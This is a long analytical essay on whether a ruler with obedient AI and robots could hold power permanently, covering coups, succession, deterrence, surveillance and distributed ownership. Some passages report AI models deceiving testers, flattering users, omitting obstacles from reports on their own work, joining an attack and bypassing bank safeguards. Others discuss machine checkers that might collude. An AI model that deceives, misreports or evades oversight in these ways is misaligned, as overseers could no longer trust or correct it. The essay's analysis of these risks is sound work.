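Insiders have been a much greater danger to dictators than crowds have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them lost it.

| How the leader lost power | Number of leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
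| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count leaves out natural deaths, elections and orderly successions, so insiders removed less than 68% of all dictators. "Insiders" includes civilians as well as officers. Leonid Brezhnev, for example, replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 without a military coup.

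The pattern has changed since the Cold War. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012 and included peaceful exits. Military coups accounted for almost half of autocrats' exits from power in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10% in the decade before 2012. The share of revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War ended. They suggest that coups declined partly because there were fewer military regimes and partly because Western governments began to cut aid after coups.

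How a leader falls also affects what comes next. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45% of revolts that ousted a leader but only 10% of successful coups. If robots prevented revolts but not palace coups, rulers would still sometimes fall, but their subjects would gain much less from it.

Svolik's explanation of why insiders have power over a dictator also suggests how robots could remove that power. A dictator usually needs generals, officials and party leaders because he can't control the country alone, and they can threaten to replace him if he takes too much power. Some dictators escape this threat by taking power gradually, while their allies hesitate because they aren't sure a rebellion would succeed. Eventually the allies are too weak to stop them. Svolik calls these rulers established autocrats, and his examples include Stalin, who died of a stroke, and Fidel Castro,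 who retired after about half a century in power. An owner of obedient robots would need hardly any allies, so he could have from the start the kind of power that Stalin built up gradually.

A ruler with an automated army would still need somebody to hold the keys that control it. If he has the only copy, he can lose it or a thief can steal it. If he divides the key into five pieces, gives each to a different aide, and sets the machines to obey any three, then any three aides can depose him, or paralyse the army by refusing to use their pieces. If he keeps three of the pieces himself, a thief again needs to rob only him.

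The owner could make the machines obey only his face or voice, but then he would have to trust whoever maintained the recognition software. Technicians can be dangerous without rank or troops. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied a huge number of secret files from the US National Security Agency, a highly security-conscious organisation. The owner could have machines do the maintenance instead of technicians, but he would then be relying on the machines' obedience.

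The insiders' best chance to stop the ruler would come early. A ruler who automates one brigade at a time takes power in the kind of small steps Svolik describes, and each step may look too minor to justify a rebellion. A general who could have stopped the first robot brigade may have no troops left to command by the time he recognises the threat.

### Death and the heir

The political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote in 1968 that rule by one individual is the simplest political system and also the least stable. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* quotes this and compares two newly independent African states that had both seemed headed for durable authoritarian rule. In Guinea, soldiers seized power about a week after President Sékou Touré died in 1984. In Tanzania, President Julius Nyerere stepped down in 1985, and his party still governs the country.

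Families can also manage a succession, even when the chosen heir dies. Hafez al-Asad of Syria prepared his eldest son, Basil, to succeed him, but Basil died in a car accident in 1994. The next choice, Bashar, was training as an eye doctor in London. Svolik describes how Hafez spent his last years removing Bashar's potential challengers. Bashar took over in 2000 and ruled until rebels drove him out in 2024.

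Naming an heir is itself dangerous, because the heir gains the most from the ruler's removal. In 1995 the emir of Qatar's son, who was both crown prince and defence minister, took the throne while his father was in Switzerland. The owner of a robot army would have to decide when to give his heir control of it. An heir who gets control early could immediately use it against the owner. If control passes automatically when the owner dies, the heir has a reason to hasten his death. If no one is set to receive control, the army will have no commander once the owner dies.

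An aging ruler can become unfit to govern before he dies. In 1987 Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had doctors certify that the 84-year-old president, Habib Bourguiba, was unfit to govern, and then took his place. Robots would need a rule for such cases. If they accept a medical certificate, whoever controls the doctors can depose the ruler. If they accept no evidence of incapacity, they will keep obeying a ruler who no longer understands his own orders.

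Medicine that stopped ageing would remove natural decline and the deadline for choosing an heir, but it wouldn't make the ruler immortal. A British man in his mid-twenties has roughly a one in 2,000 chance of dying each year, mostly from causes other than ageing. A ruler who kept that risk would have an even chance of living another 1,400 years or so. Guards and good doctors could lower the risk, but enemies could raise it. A longer life would also give him more time to change his mind.

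He could leave an AI system in charge instead. It could take over the moment he died, which would avoid both an heir tempted to seize power early and a fight between brothers over the succession. This is the strongest reply to the succession objection, but it works only if the system keeps following his wishes after he can no longer correct it.

The ruler would also have to decide when to replace that system, and each replacement would be a kind of succession. A newer model can be less obedient than its predecessor, even when both come from the same company. GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception in OpenAI's tests than its predecessors had, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI could cancel the release because people still chose the next model. After the ruler's death, the AI system would have to choose its own successor or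 never be replaced. Keeping the old system is safer as long as nobody outside the monopoly is building a better one.

### What the ruler doesn't know

In December 1989, after riots in the city of Timișoara, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu held a rally in Bucharest to condemn the rioters. About 100,000 people came, and the crowd turned on him. The protests spread, the army stopped using force, and soldiers soon arrested and shot him. Ceaușescu would not have held the rally if he had known what his people thought of him.

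The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he can't distinguish his supporters from people who are pretending to support him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Svolik adds that secrecy makes it hard for a dictator's allies to see whether he is preparing to act against them. Regular meetings of a politburo or ruling council make it easier to notice when somebody breaks the rules.

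Dictators also get bad information about the economy. In a 2022 study, Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about a third. In 1958, during Mao's Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials competed to report record harvests and put the national grain crop at nearly twice its true size. The state took grain on the basis of those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

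But Mao kept power until he died. An owner who didn't depend on his subjects' work could survive even larger mistakes, as long as those mistakes didn't damage the machines or his control of them.

Weak innovation would also end a ruler's monopoly only if an outsider overtook him, or if he needed to invent something to deal with a threat and couldn't. Without rivals, he could stay in power even if slow progress left him poorer. Autocracy can hold back research. The Soviet Union effectively banned genetics in 1948 because a favoured scientist, Trofim Lysenko, rejected it, and Soviet biology fell decades behind. But Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson found in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run, which suggests that autocracy lowers incomes without ruining the economy. Repression also doesn't harm every kind of research. In their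 study of Chinese facial recognition, Beraja and colleagues linked the cameras to fewer protests, but they also found that the companies supplying the police produced more new software for commercial customers.

AI might solve the information problem. An AI adviser has no family or career to protect, so it could report bad news that human officials would be afraid to deliver. It could also read everyone's messages and tell the ruler what people say in private. Ceaușescu had informers throughout Romania, but nobody could quickly summarise all their reports for him.

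Current AI models aren't reliably candid. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Developers train models partly on such preferences. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much, and the company said it had given too much weight to their approval. A ruler who gave bad news low ratings would train his AI system to leave it out, just as he would teach human ministers to do. The system might learn faster than the ministers, because every one of his reactions could become training data.

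Models can also mislead people without flattering them. In thezvi's account, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The analysis ran to more than a thousand pages and contained errors that the investigators took some time to catch. They didn't notice the model lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

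The investigators knew about this weakness, had no reason to prefer a comforting answer, and were studying only one week. A ruler would have to rely on AI summaries of an entire country for decades. He could ask several systems the same question and compare their answers, which would catch independent mistakes but not a bias they shared. So bad information seems more likely to keep him from noticing a disobedient system or a disloyal aide in time than to bring him down by itself.

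### Who checks the machines?

The obvious protection against disobedient machines is to have people check them. After the incidents of 2026, several American banks limited how long their internal AI agents could work and what the agents could access, made backup plans for shutting them down, and began recording whether a person had approved the agents' actions, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

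A bank loses little when an employee refuses to approve a payment, but a ruler who needs a person's approval before his robots can shoot has given that person the power to refuse, which he wanted the robots to remove. Human checks on the machines bring back some human leverage, but without them he depends entirely on the machines.

The monopolist wouldn't need many people to approve what his robots do. Suppose he has a million robots, and each needs approval once a day. If a person spends five minutes on each request and works eight hours a day, he needs about 10,400 people. If software handles routine cases and passes on only one in a hundred, he needs about 104. That is a tiny fraction of the human army he would otherwise need, and few enough for him to pay and to watch very closely.

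But each of those 104 people would also be powerful. Together they could disarm him, and they might use that power for themselves rather than for the public. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, whose job was to protect the Roman emperor, killed him and auctioned the throne. Human checks therefore restore leverage to some people, but not necessarily to ordinary people. Ordinary people would benefit more if the checkers were numerous, came from all over the country, and went back to live among their neighbours after a short term, but a ruler has no reason to arrange that.

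He could try to limit the checkers' power by letting them stop the robots but not command them, or by letting them only report problems to him. If they can stop the robots, they can still disarm him. Reporting alone gives them less leverage, but he then has to understand the warning and act on it in time, and his only remedy may be to switch off the army.

He could also use machines to check other machines. This avoids the dilemma if the checkers fail independently of the machines they check and never cooperate with them. The July attack is a reason to doubt that current models meet either condition. A later generation might meet both, which would mostly remove the dilemma and, with it, one of the best reasons to expect the monopoly to end. Whether the dilemma persists therefore depends more on future engineering than on politics.

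### Rulers in name only

Borretti expects rulers themselves to remove the human checks, because a state that keeps them will lose to one that doesn't. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the government is the last group of people the machines replace. A president needs sleep and knows a fraction of what his AI advisers know. If another country attacks at night, an AI commander could organise the counterattack before anyone had woken him. Each state therefore hands over a few more decisions, until its leaders are what Borretti calls "ceremonial" and only read a situation report and choose from options the machines have written.

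One objection is that open societies have often beaten dictatorships, so a country where people and AI systems shared decisions might do better than one run from the top by machines. Borretti replies that those contests were between humans, who are all about equally intelligent, and that a democracy of apes would still lose to a dictatorship of people. His reply is fair if AI becomes so much more capable than people that their advice adds nothing, but he assumes such a gap without showing that it will appear.

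The argument is strongest for decisions that have to be fast, such as whether to shoot down an incoming missile. Deciding how many missiles to build can take much longer. A ruler could leave the fighting to machines and still choose whom to fight, much as presidents already leave tactics to generals. Borretti's best answer is that the machines would also choose which facts the ruler saw and which options he considered. A ruler who couldn't check either would have less control than he appeared to, even if he made every final decision.

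Rivals abroad would push a ruler who controlled only one country to hand more decisions to machines. A ruler who controlled the whole world could make decisions slowly without risking defeat in a war. But he would probably have gained that position by delegating more than his rivals did, and he might find it hard to take decisions back from machines that had made them for years.

Figureheads can last a long time. From the 1190s until 1868, military governments run by shoguns or their regents held most of the power in Japan, while the emperors kept their titles. A ruler who had become a figurehead for his machines might still think he was in control, because they would carry out whichever option he picked. To find out whether he was, he would have to give an order they had advised against, and if he depended on them, he might be afraid to try.

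## What could end the monopoly from outside

Even a ruler whose machines always obeyed him could lose a war, so the argument for permanence includes a sixth premise, that nothing outside the territory ends the monopoly. A ruler of one country has to deal with foreign governments that already have armies, while the danger to a ruler of the whole world is that somebody builds a rival power from scratch.

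### Neighbours and alliances

The ruler of one automated country may still be weaker than his neighbours combined. In 1813 Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden and Britain fought Napoleon together, and they took Paris the next year. But France's enemies had needed two decades and several failed alliances to defeat him. In 1805 Prussia stayed out of the war while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia, and a year later he destroyed the Prussian army. Each member of an alliance would rather let the others fight, and a ruler can offer each of them a separate peace.

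An alliance that waits could lose its chance to end the monopoly if automation makes the monopolist's economy grow faster than its own. If the monopolist's strength grew by 30% a year and the alliance's by 3%, an alliance that started out twice as strong would lose its advantage in about three years.

If he has nuclear weapons, an alliance probably can't remove him by force. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security, points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but little ability to make it do anything it strongly objects to. Nuclear deterrence therefore helps a monopoly survive in one country, but also makes it harder for that monopoly to spread to the rest of the world.

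### Could a smaller nuclear state still deter him?

A country can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its own weapons would survive to do terrible damage in return. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to take that ability away. An attacker could destroy all the weapons on the ground and at sea, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles fired in response.

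Destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons is hard because small chances of failure add up. Suppose the country has ten submarines at sea and 100 trucks carrying missiles, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33% chance of destroying all 110. To raise that to 99%, the chance of missing each target would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. A single submarine that survives may carry as many as 200 warheads.

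AI could help an attacker find submarines by combining sonar, satellite images and magnetic readings, or find missile trucks by going through pictures of an entire country. But Lalwani and Winter-Levy think the defender has many cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as hanging netting over roads, building fake trucks and playing submarine recordings underwater. The attacker also can't rehearse, because a realistic test would look like the start of a war. Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation, because British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to strike back if an attack has destroyed the country.

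Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the cost of attacking nuclear forces has been their main protection. Large fleets of radar satellites could search for submarine wakes, and underwater drones could then follow the submarines. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived the attack. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country without comparable AI might then pay more for each new missile than its rival would pay to stop it.

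His own figures make this look optimistic. At the two rocket companies he uses as examples, research, development and administration account for 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. In his illustration of missile defence, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so even a tenfold cut would only make their costs equal. Full automation could lower costs further, though, since his forecast doesn't rely on progress in robotics.

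An attacker with good missile defences doesn't need a perfect first strike. If he destroys 99% of 110 targets, about one survives on average, and he might be able to intercept what it launches. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, treats this combination as more plausible than a perfect strike. But it also estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop a single North Korean missile. These would take years to build, other countries would see them being built, and they wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled in by ship.

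The post concludes that nuclear weapons mostly give a country time, which is useful only if it can develop its own AI in the meantime. China would probably still be able to deter the United States if America took the lead in AI. Russia might fall so far behind that it collapsed without a war, as the Soviet Union did, and the small nuclear states would be the easiest to overpower. This ranking is one writer's guess. Still, a small state that relies on netting and decoys can't assume they will work against sensors that improve every year.

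Deterrence also works only if the attacker has something to lose. A commenter under the post points out that an automated power could restore its AI systems from backups and rebuild after a nuclear strike. A ruler who neither needed nor cared about his people might accept losing several cities, which an elected government would do almost anything to avoid. The smaller state would have to threaten something he did care about, such as his factories or his own life, so he would have a strong reason to spread out the factories and hide. Automation could therefore weaken deterrence even if nobody learned to find submarines.

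### The American atomic monopoly

The closest historical test is the period when only the United States had atomic bombs. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The United States also had the world's largest economy during those four years, but it didn't take over the world.

It probably couldn't have. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on Soviet policy in those years, gives the size of the American arsenal.

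| Year | American warheads |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 American bombers could carry atomic bombs, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In a practice attack after General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, no crew hit the target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, one plan called for 196 bombs when the United States had nine, because the planners had no reliable information about the stockpile. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions. American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe within six months and that atomic bombing alone would not defeat it.

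Many Americans also didn't want to use the advantage. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed their country should never strike first. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

Others wanted to give up the monopoly before it disappeared. In June 1945 a group of physicists led by James Franck warned that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret indefinitely. A year later the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy, but the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly and declined to endorse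 it.

The monopoly did give the United States some leverage. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin, but it prepared little for a wider war and backed down after an airlift kept the city supplied. The book chapter attributes this caution partly to fear of American bombs, though it notes that there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, expected the US nuclear monopoly to last 20 years. The American Spectator's *No Monopoly on Mass Destruction* explains that he was relying on exclusive contracts with the world's uranium suppliers. But the Soviet Union found uranium at home and in Eastern Europe. It also had spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was roughly a copy of it.

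The physicist Georgy Flyorov had urged Stalin in 1942 to start an atomic bomb programme, and even with the spies' information, Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. In 1951 they tested a design of their own that was lighter and nearly twice as powerful as their first bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two, so the American monopoly would probably have been short even without it.

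Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the parallel between nuclear weapons and superintelligent AI imperfect. A bomb can destroy a city but can't patrol it or build more bombs. Automated factories could produce the army that the United States lacked during its nuclear monopoly, and their owner wouldn't have to worry about how voters would react to a surprise attack. The American case is therefore weak evidence that an AI monopolist would show restraint, but better evidence that rivals catch up when they know something is possible and have their own country to work in. A world ruler could deny rivals a country, but people would still know that the machines are possible.

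### Building the machines again

Training an AI system of a given ability takes less computing every year, because researchers find better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the fall at roughly threefold a year. If a system takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and the trend continues, an equally capable one will in ten years take

10²⁶/3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations.

An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. Training today's system would therefore take about 8,000 of these chips running for a year, while training the later one would take a single chip seven weeks. A monopolist could begin by monitoring large data centres but would eventually have to monitor the computers on people's desks.

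The threefold figure is very uncertain. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 380 if it halved every 14 months, and by a factor of about 17 million if it halved every 5 months.

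| Computing needed halves every | Fall per year | Operations needed after ten years | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 2.6 × 10²³ | 21 years |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 7 weeks |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 hours |

The interval describes the past, and extending it by ten years is speculation. Any ability must require some minimum amount of computing, though nobody knows how much. The past gains also came from thousands of researchers who published their methods and experimented on large computers. If a monopolist banned that work, progress outside his own laboratories could slow to almost nothing. But his own researchers, human or artificial, would keep finding better methods unless he stopped them too, and one leak could give outsiders years of progress.

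Someone who secretly rebuilt today's best AI system would still be far from overthrowing the ruler, who would have ten more years of AI progress and all the robots. The rebuilt system would be most dangerous if it could help with a task that doesn't require better AI than his, such as finding a flaw in the software that runs his army.

### Policing rivals

The main reply, made by Finnveden and colleagues, is that a ruler with nearly all the world's resources would have enough to watch everyone with loyal AI systems. Those systems could look for anyone trying to build a rival system.

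The police would have to stop almost every attempt to build a forbidden AI system. If 1,000 groups a year try and the police stop 99.9% of them, one group a year succeeds on average. To keep the chance of any success down to one in a thousand each year, the police could miss only one attempt in a million.

Catching every serious attempt to break the monopoly may be easier than it sounds, because each attempt probably takes many suspicious steps. If a project takes six steps and the police have a 90% chance of noticing each one, it escapes notice one time in a million, assuming the chances are independent. But a group that finds a blind spot, such as a building where the cameras don't work, may be able to take all six steps there. Cheaper computing also reduces the number of steps, since a group that needs only one chip doesn't have to buy thousands.

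The ruler could control the supply of chips instead of watching the people who might use them. The physics of atomic bombs has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have the bombs, partly because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make. Advanced chips are also hard to make. If he owned every factory that produced them, he could refuse to sell any to the public and wait for the old ones to wear out. If the computing power needed for AI kept falling for long enough, simpler chips would do, and he would have to restrict those too.

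All of this assumes that the watchers stay loyal and that the monopolist dominates the world. If he controls only one country, a rival abroad can build the system he has forbidden. The watchers also have to understand what they are watching, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest that he might have to ban any AI more advanced than his own. They are most uncertain about hacking, because a world with one centre of power might have weaknesses that a divided world doesn't.

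### Weapons that favour the attacker

A new weapon could make the ruler's advantage in numbers less useful. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and used them to hit bombers at airfields thousands of kilometres from the front. The drones cost a tiny fraction of what the bombers did.

But by Orwell's test, a weapon that favours attackers helps rebels only if it is also cheap. Cannon made castles much easier to capture, but they were expensive and often helped kings defeat rebellious nobles. Rebels would also have to build the weapon in secret. It would have to do damage almost everywhere at once, because a world ruler could keep spare factories and copies of his AI systems on every continent.

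In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that surprises of this kind will eventually end because nothing important will be left to invent. This is speculative, and a ruler who gains power long before that point would still be vulnerable to such surprises. His best protection until then may be that he owns almost all the laboratories and would probably discover a new weapon first.

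### Natural disasters

Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. If that were the only risk a monopoly faced each century, it would have an even chance of lasting about 700,000 years.

An automated regime might survive natural disasters even better. The worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mostly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Machines that ran on nuclear power could keep going, and no natural virus could infect them. But solar storms are a greater danger to machines than to people. In March 1989, one cut off power to about six million people in Quebec for around nine hours. A ruler could protect his most important equipment if he shielded it before the storm.

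Smaller disasters have helped bring down governments by turning people against them. After an earthquake destroyed much of Managua in 1972, the Nicaraguan ruler Anastasio Somoza and his allies stole relief money. This angered businessmen who had tolerated him, and rebels overthrew him in 1979. An owner of robots could survive such anger more easily, unless the disaster also disabled his robots.

### Space

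Any account of settling other stars is speculative, but the subject matters to a claim that one ruler could keep power for millions of years. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, whoever reached one first could keep it indefinitely.

That might help people who wanted to escape. Suppose a group leaves for the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, at half the speed of light. Ten years later the ruler sends a ship after them at 90% of light speed. The group arrives after 8.4 years and has about six years to prepare before the ship gets there. Moving to Mars wouldn't give them the same protection, since spacecraft can already reach it in months.

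The group would first have to build a starship without his noticing. He could also send his own machines ahead of the group, which would have nowhere to escape to once he controlled every place it could reach. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output. This is far beyond anything people can do now, because the sun gives off about as much energy in one second as humanity uses in 600,000 years.

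The ruler's own colonies might become rivals. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a colony there would have to govern itself. Finnveden and colleagues think colonies could stay loyal for as long as they lasted if they all had perfect copies of the same goals and agreed on rules for settling disputes. If the goals drifted anyway, the ruler would have armed his competitors. He might also meet aliens more powerful than himself, though Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which this is probably billions of years away.

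An independent colony would end his monopoly over humanity as a whole, but it wouldn't necessarily free anyone on Earth. If distance kept him from conquering the colony, it would probably also keep the colonists from liberating Earth.

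## Distributed ownership of AI and whether it would last

It may be easier to prevent a monopoly of force than to end one. The most popular proposal for preventing it is distributed ownership of AI and robots. Supporters use the phrase for at least five arrangements:

- income claims, where people receive money from machines that somebody else runs, through shares, a citizens' dividend or a public fund;
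- votes in the firms that run the machines;
- personal possession, where people keep robots at home or run AI models on their own computers;
- rivalry, where several firms or states each run their own machines;
- divided command, where armed machines act only if several people approve, or refuse orders that break the law.

A general who commands a country's robot army could decide to stop honouring its arrangement for distributing ownership of AI. Whether he would face any obstacle depends on which of the five arrangements the country has chosen.

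### A share of the income

In an IZA World of Labor article on who owns the robots, the economist Richard Freeman asks readers to imagine a machine that can do their job and earn their wage. If they own the machine, they keep their income and gain free time, but if somebody else owns it, they have to look for worse-paid work. Freeman would rather have workers own capital than live on benefits, because he doesn't see governments moving towards more redistribution. He also fears a new feudalism in which a few billionaires dominate governments as well as markets. That fear is the best reason to think the distribution of income affects who controls force, since it is harder to buy the government that commands the army when nobody is vastly richer than everyone else.

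Many countries have tried mild versions of distributed ownership. The United States introduced tax breaks for employee share plans in 1974, and firms with such plans employ about 11 million people. France made profit-sharing compulsory in the 1960s. Freeman cites evidence that firms do better on average when workers have a stake, because people work harder and smarter. Full automation would remove that benefit and leave firms with no employees to own shares. His later paper, *Ownership When AI Robots Do More of the Work and Earn More of the Income*, adds pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds as ways to spread ownership that don't require anyone to have a job.

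Politicians have begun to propose such funds for AI. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make certain AI companies give half their equity to a public fund, which would pay the public as its holdings grew. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or shareholders could challenge this under the Constitution, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain and cites a poll in which only 7% of people expected the country to share AI's benefits fairly.

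The general can end all of these payments from his office. Even elected governments have cut payments or taken savings that people were counting on. In 2016 the governor of Alaska cut that year's dividend from the state's oil fund roughly in half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to. In 2008 Argentina's government took over the private pension savings of millions of workers. Alaskans and Argentines could at least vote against the politicians responsible, while people living on dividends under a robot army would have no vote that counted and no work to withhold. The dividends would have spread money but not force, so they could protect only people who had already used the money to buy machines of their own or to move abroad.

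### Votes that count until they don't

Shareholders with votes can replace the directors who decide whom a firm's machines obey. They could, in principle, use this power to remove a chief executive who was building a private army. But votes often stay concentrated even when the income from shares is widely spread. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but controls about 61% of the votes.

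The American bill would also give the federal government votes and board seats. A single seven-member commission could then become the most powerful shareholder in every company the law covered, which would concentrate control even though the plan is meant to spread income. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends small public stakes with limited voting rights instead. That would keep politicians from running AI firms, but citizens would again have a claim to income and no say in how the firms are run. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may welcome the state as a shareholder as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

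Shareholders' votes also depend on courts that the army obeys. In 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, and the state then used huge tax bills to break the company up. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion, and Russia refused to pay. The general could treat shareholders the same way, with less legal process.

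### Robots at home

Robots and AI models are harder to take away when people hold them personally. A general who wanted to seize a million household robots would have to find and collect them, and until then they could keep growing food and repairing roofs. Nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it.

Still, households may own their robots without controlling them. If a manufacturer can change a robot's behaviour with an overnight update, the manufacturer controls it, and the general can ask the manufacturer to use that control. Households would also depend on others for chips, spare parts and electricity. And robots built for work such as digging potatoes would be of little use against armed ones.

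In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. He therefore criticises people who want to spread powerful AI without caring whether it favours attackers. If it does, he expects that somebody will eventually offer protection and stay in power permanently.

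Among the projects supporters have tried, Buterin lists open-source vaccines, work on clean indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. 80,000 Hours reports that the incubator Entrepreneur First started a programme for companies inspired by his idea. But most of these projects protect people from viruses, hackers or lies, not from armed force. Solar panels and batteries would help a town live without the general's power grid, but they wouldn't keep his robots out of the town. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that markets supply too little defence because people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. He thinks Buterin hasn't solved this problem. Buterin has since experimented with ways of funding projects that benefit everyone, but none is yet close to the scale of a defence budget.

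### Rivals

If twenty AI firms compete in the general's country, he has to deal with twenty boards of directors instead of one. The firms could all refuse to supply him, but each would be tempted to do so anyway to win the contract. They have no weapons, so competition between them divides control of production but leaves armed force under a single command.

Rival states limit how far the general can go, because he doesn't command their armies. A world with several well-armed states has no monopoly of force, even if all of them are dictatorships. But this may do little for the general's subjects. North Koreans get hardly any freedom from South Korea having an army. They would gain more if they could leave. In the past, a ruler who lost too many people also lost workers, soldiers and taxes, but a ruler who owned robots could let people leave because he wouldn't depend on them.

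### Several keys to one army

Only divided command directly addresses the threat from the general. If five people in different institutions share the power to approve the robots' use, he has to win over enough of them first. Requiring more approvals makes a plot harder, but it also makes it harder for a lawful government to use the robots. Suppose each of the five has a 20% chance of joining a plot and, separately, a 20% chance of being dead, unreachable or unwilling when a lawful government needs an approval.

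| Approvals needed | Chance that plotters can use the army | Chance that a lawful government can't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

These figures assume that the five decide independently. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Besides the president, the holders were the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, who knew each other, so dividing control among three people gave little more protection than leaving it with one.

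Buterin has suggested a different kind of key for AI in general. Manufacturers would build industrial AI chips to stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would cover all chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own forces. Buterin meant this as a temporary way to pause AI development, not as protection against coups. Its great advantage against the general is that the signatories could shut down his chips by refusing to sign, without anyone having to defeat him in battle. But that would also shut down everyone else's data centres, so the general might doubt that they would do it. His robots might also run on smaller chips that the scheme didn't cover.

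Governments could also train military AI to refuse unlawful orders. Of all the arrangements, this is the only one in which the military itself might not carry out a general's unlawful order. But even if the AI judges the law correctly, the general may be able to retrain it, and the country would have to stop him before he finished. This training also doesn't protect anyone from a legislature that makes tyranny lawful. No country has yet tested any of this with a robot army.

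### When a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose a country or the world does manage to divide force among several owners. Whether it stays divided depends on how much an advantage in strength is worth in a fight. Economists often write the chance that a side with strength *x* beats a side with strength *y* as

*x*^*k*/(*x*^*k* + *y*^*k*),

where *k* measures how decisive superior strength is.

| *k* | Chance of winning with 10% more strength | Chance of winning with twice the strength |
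|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% |
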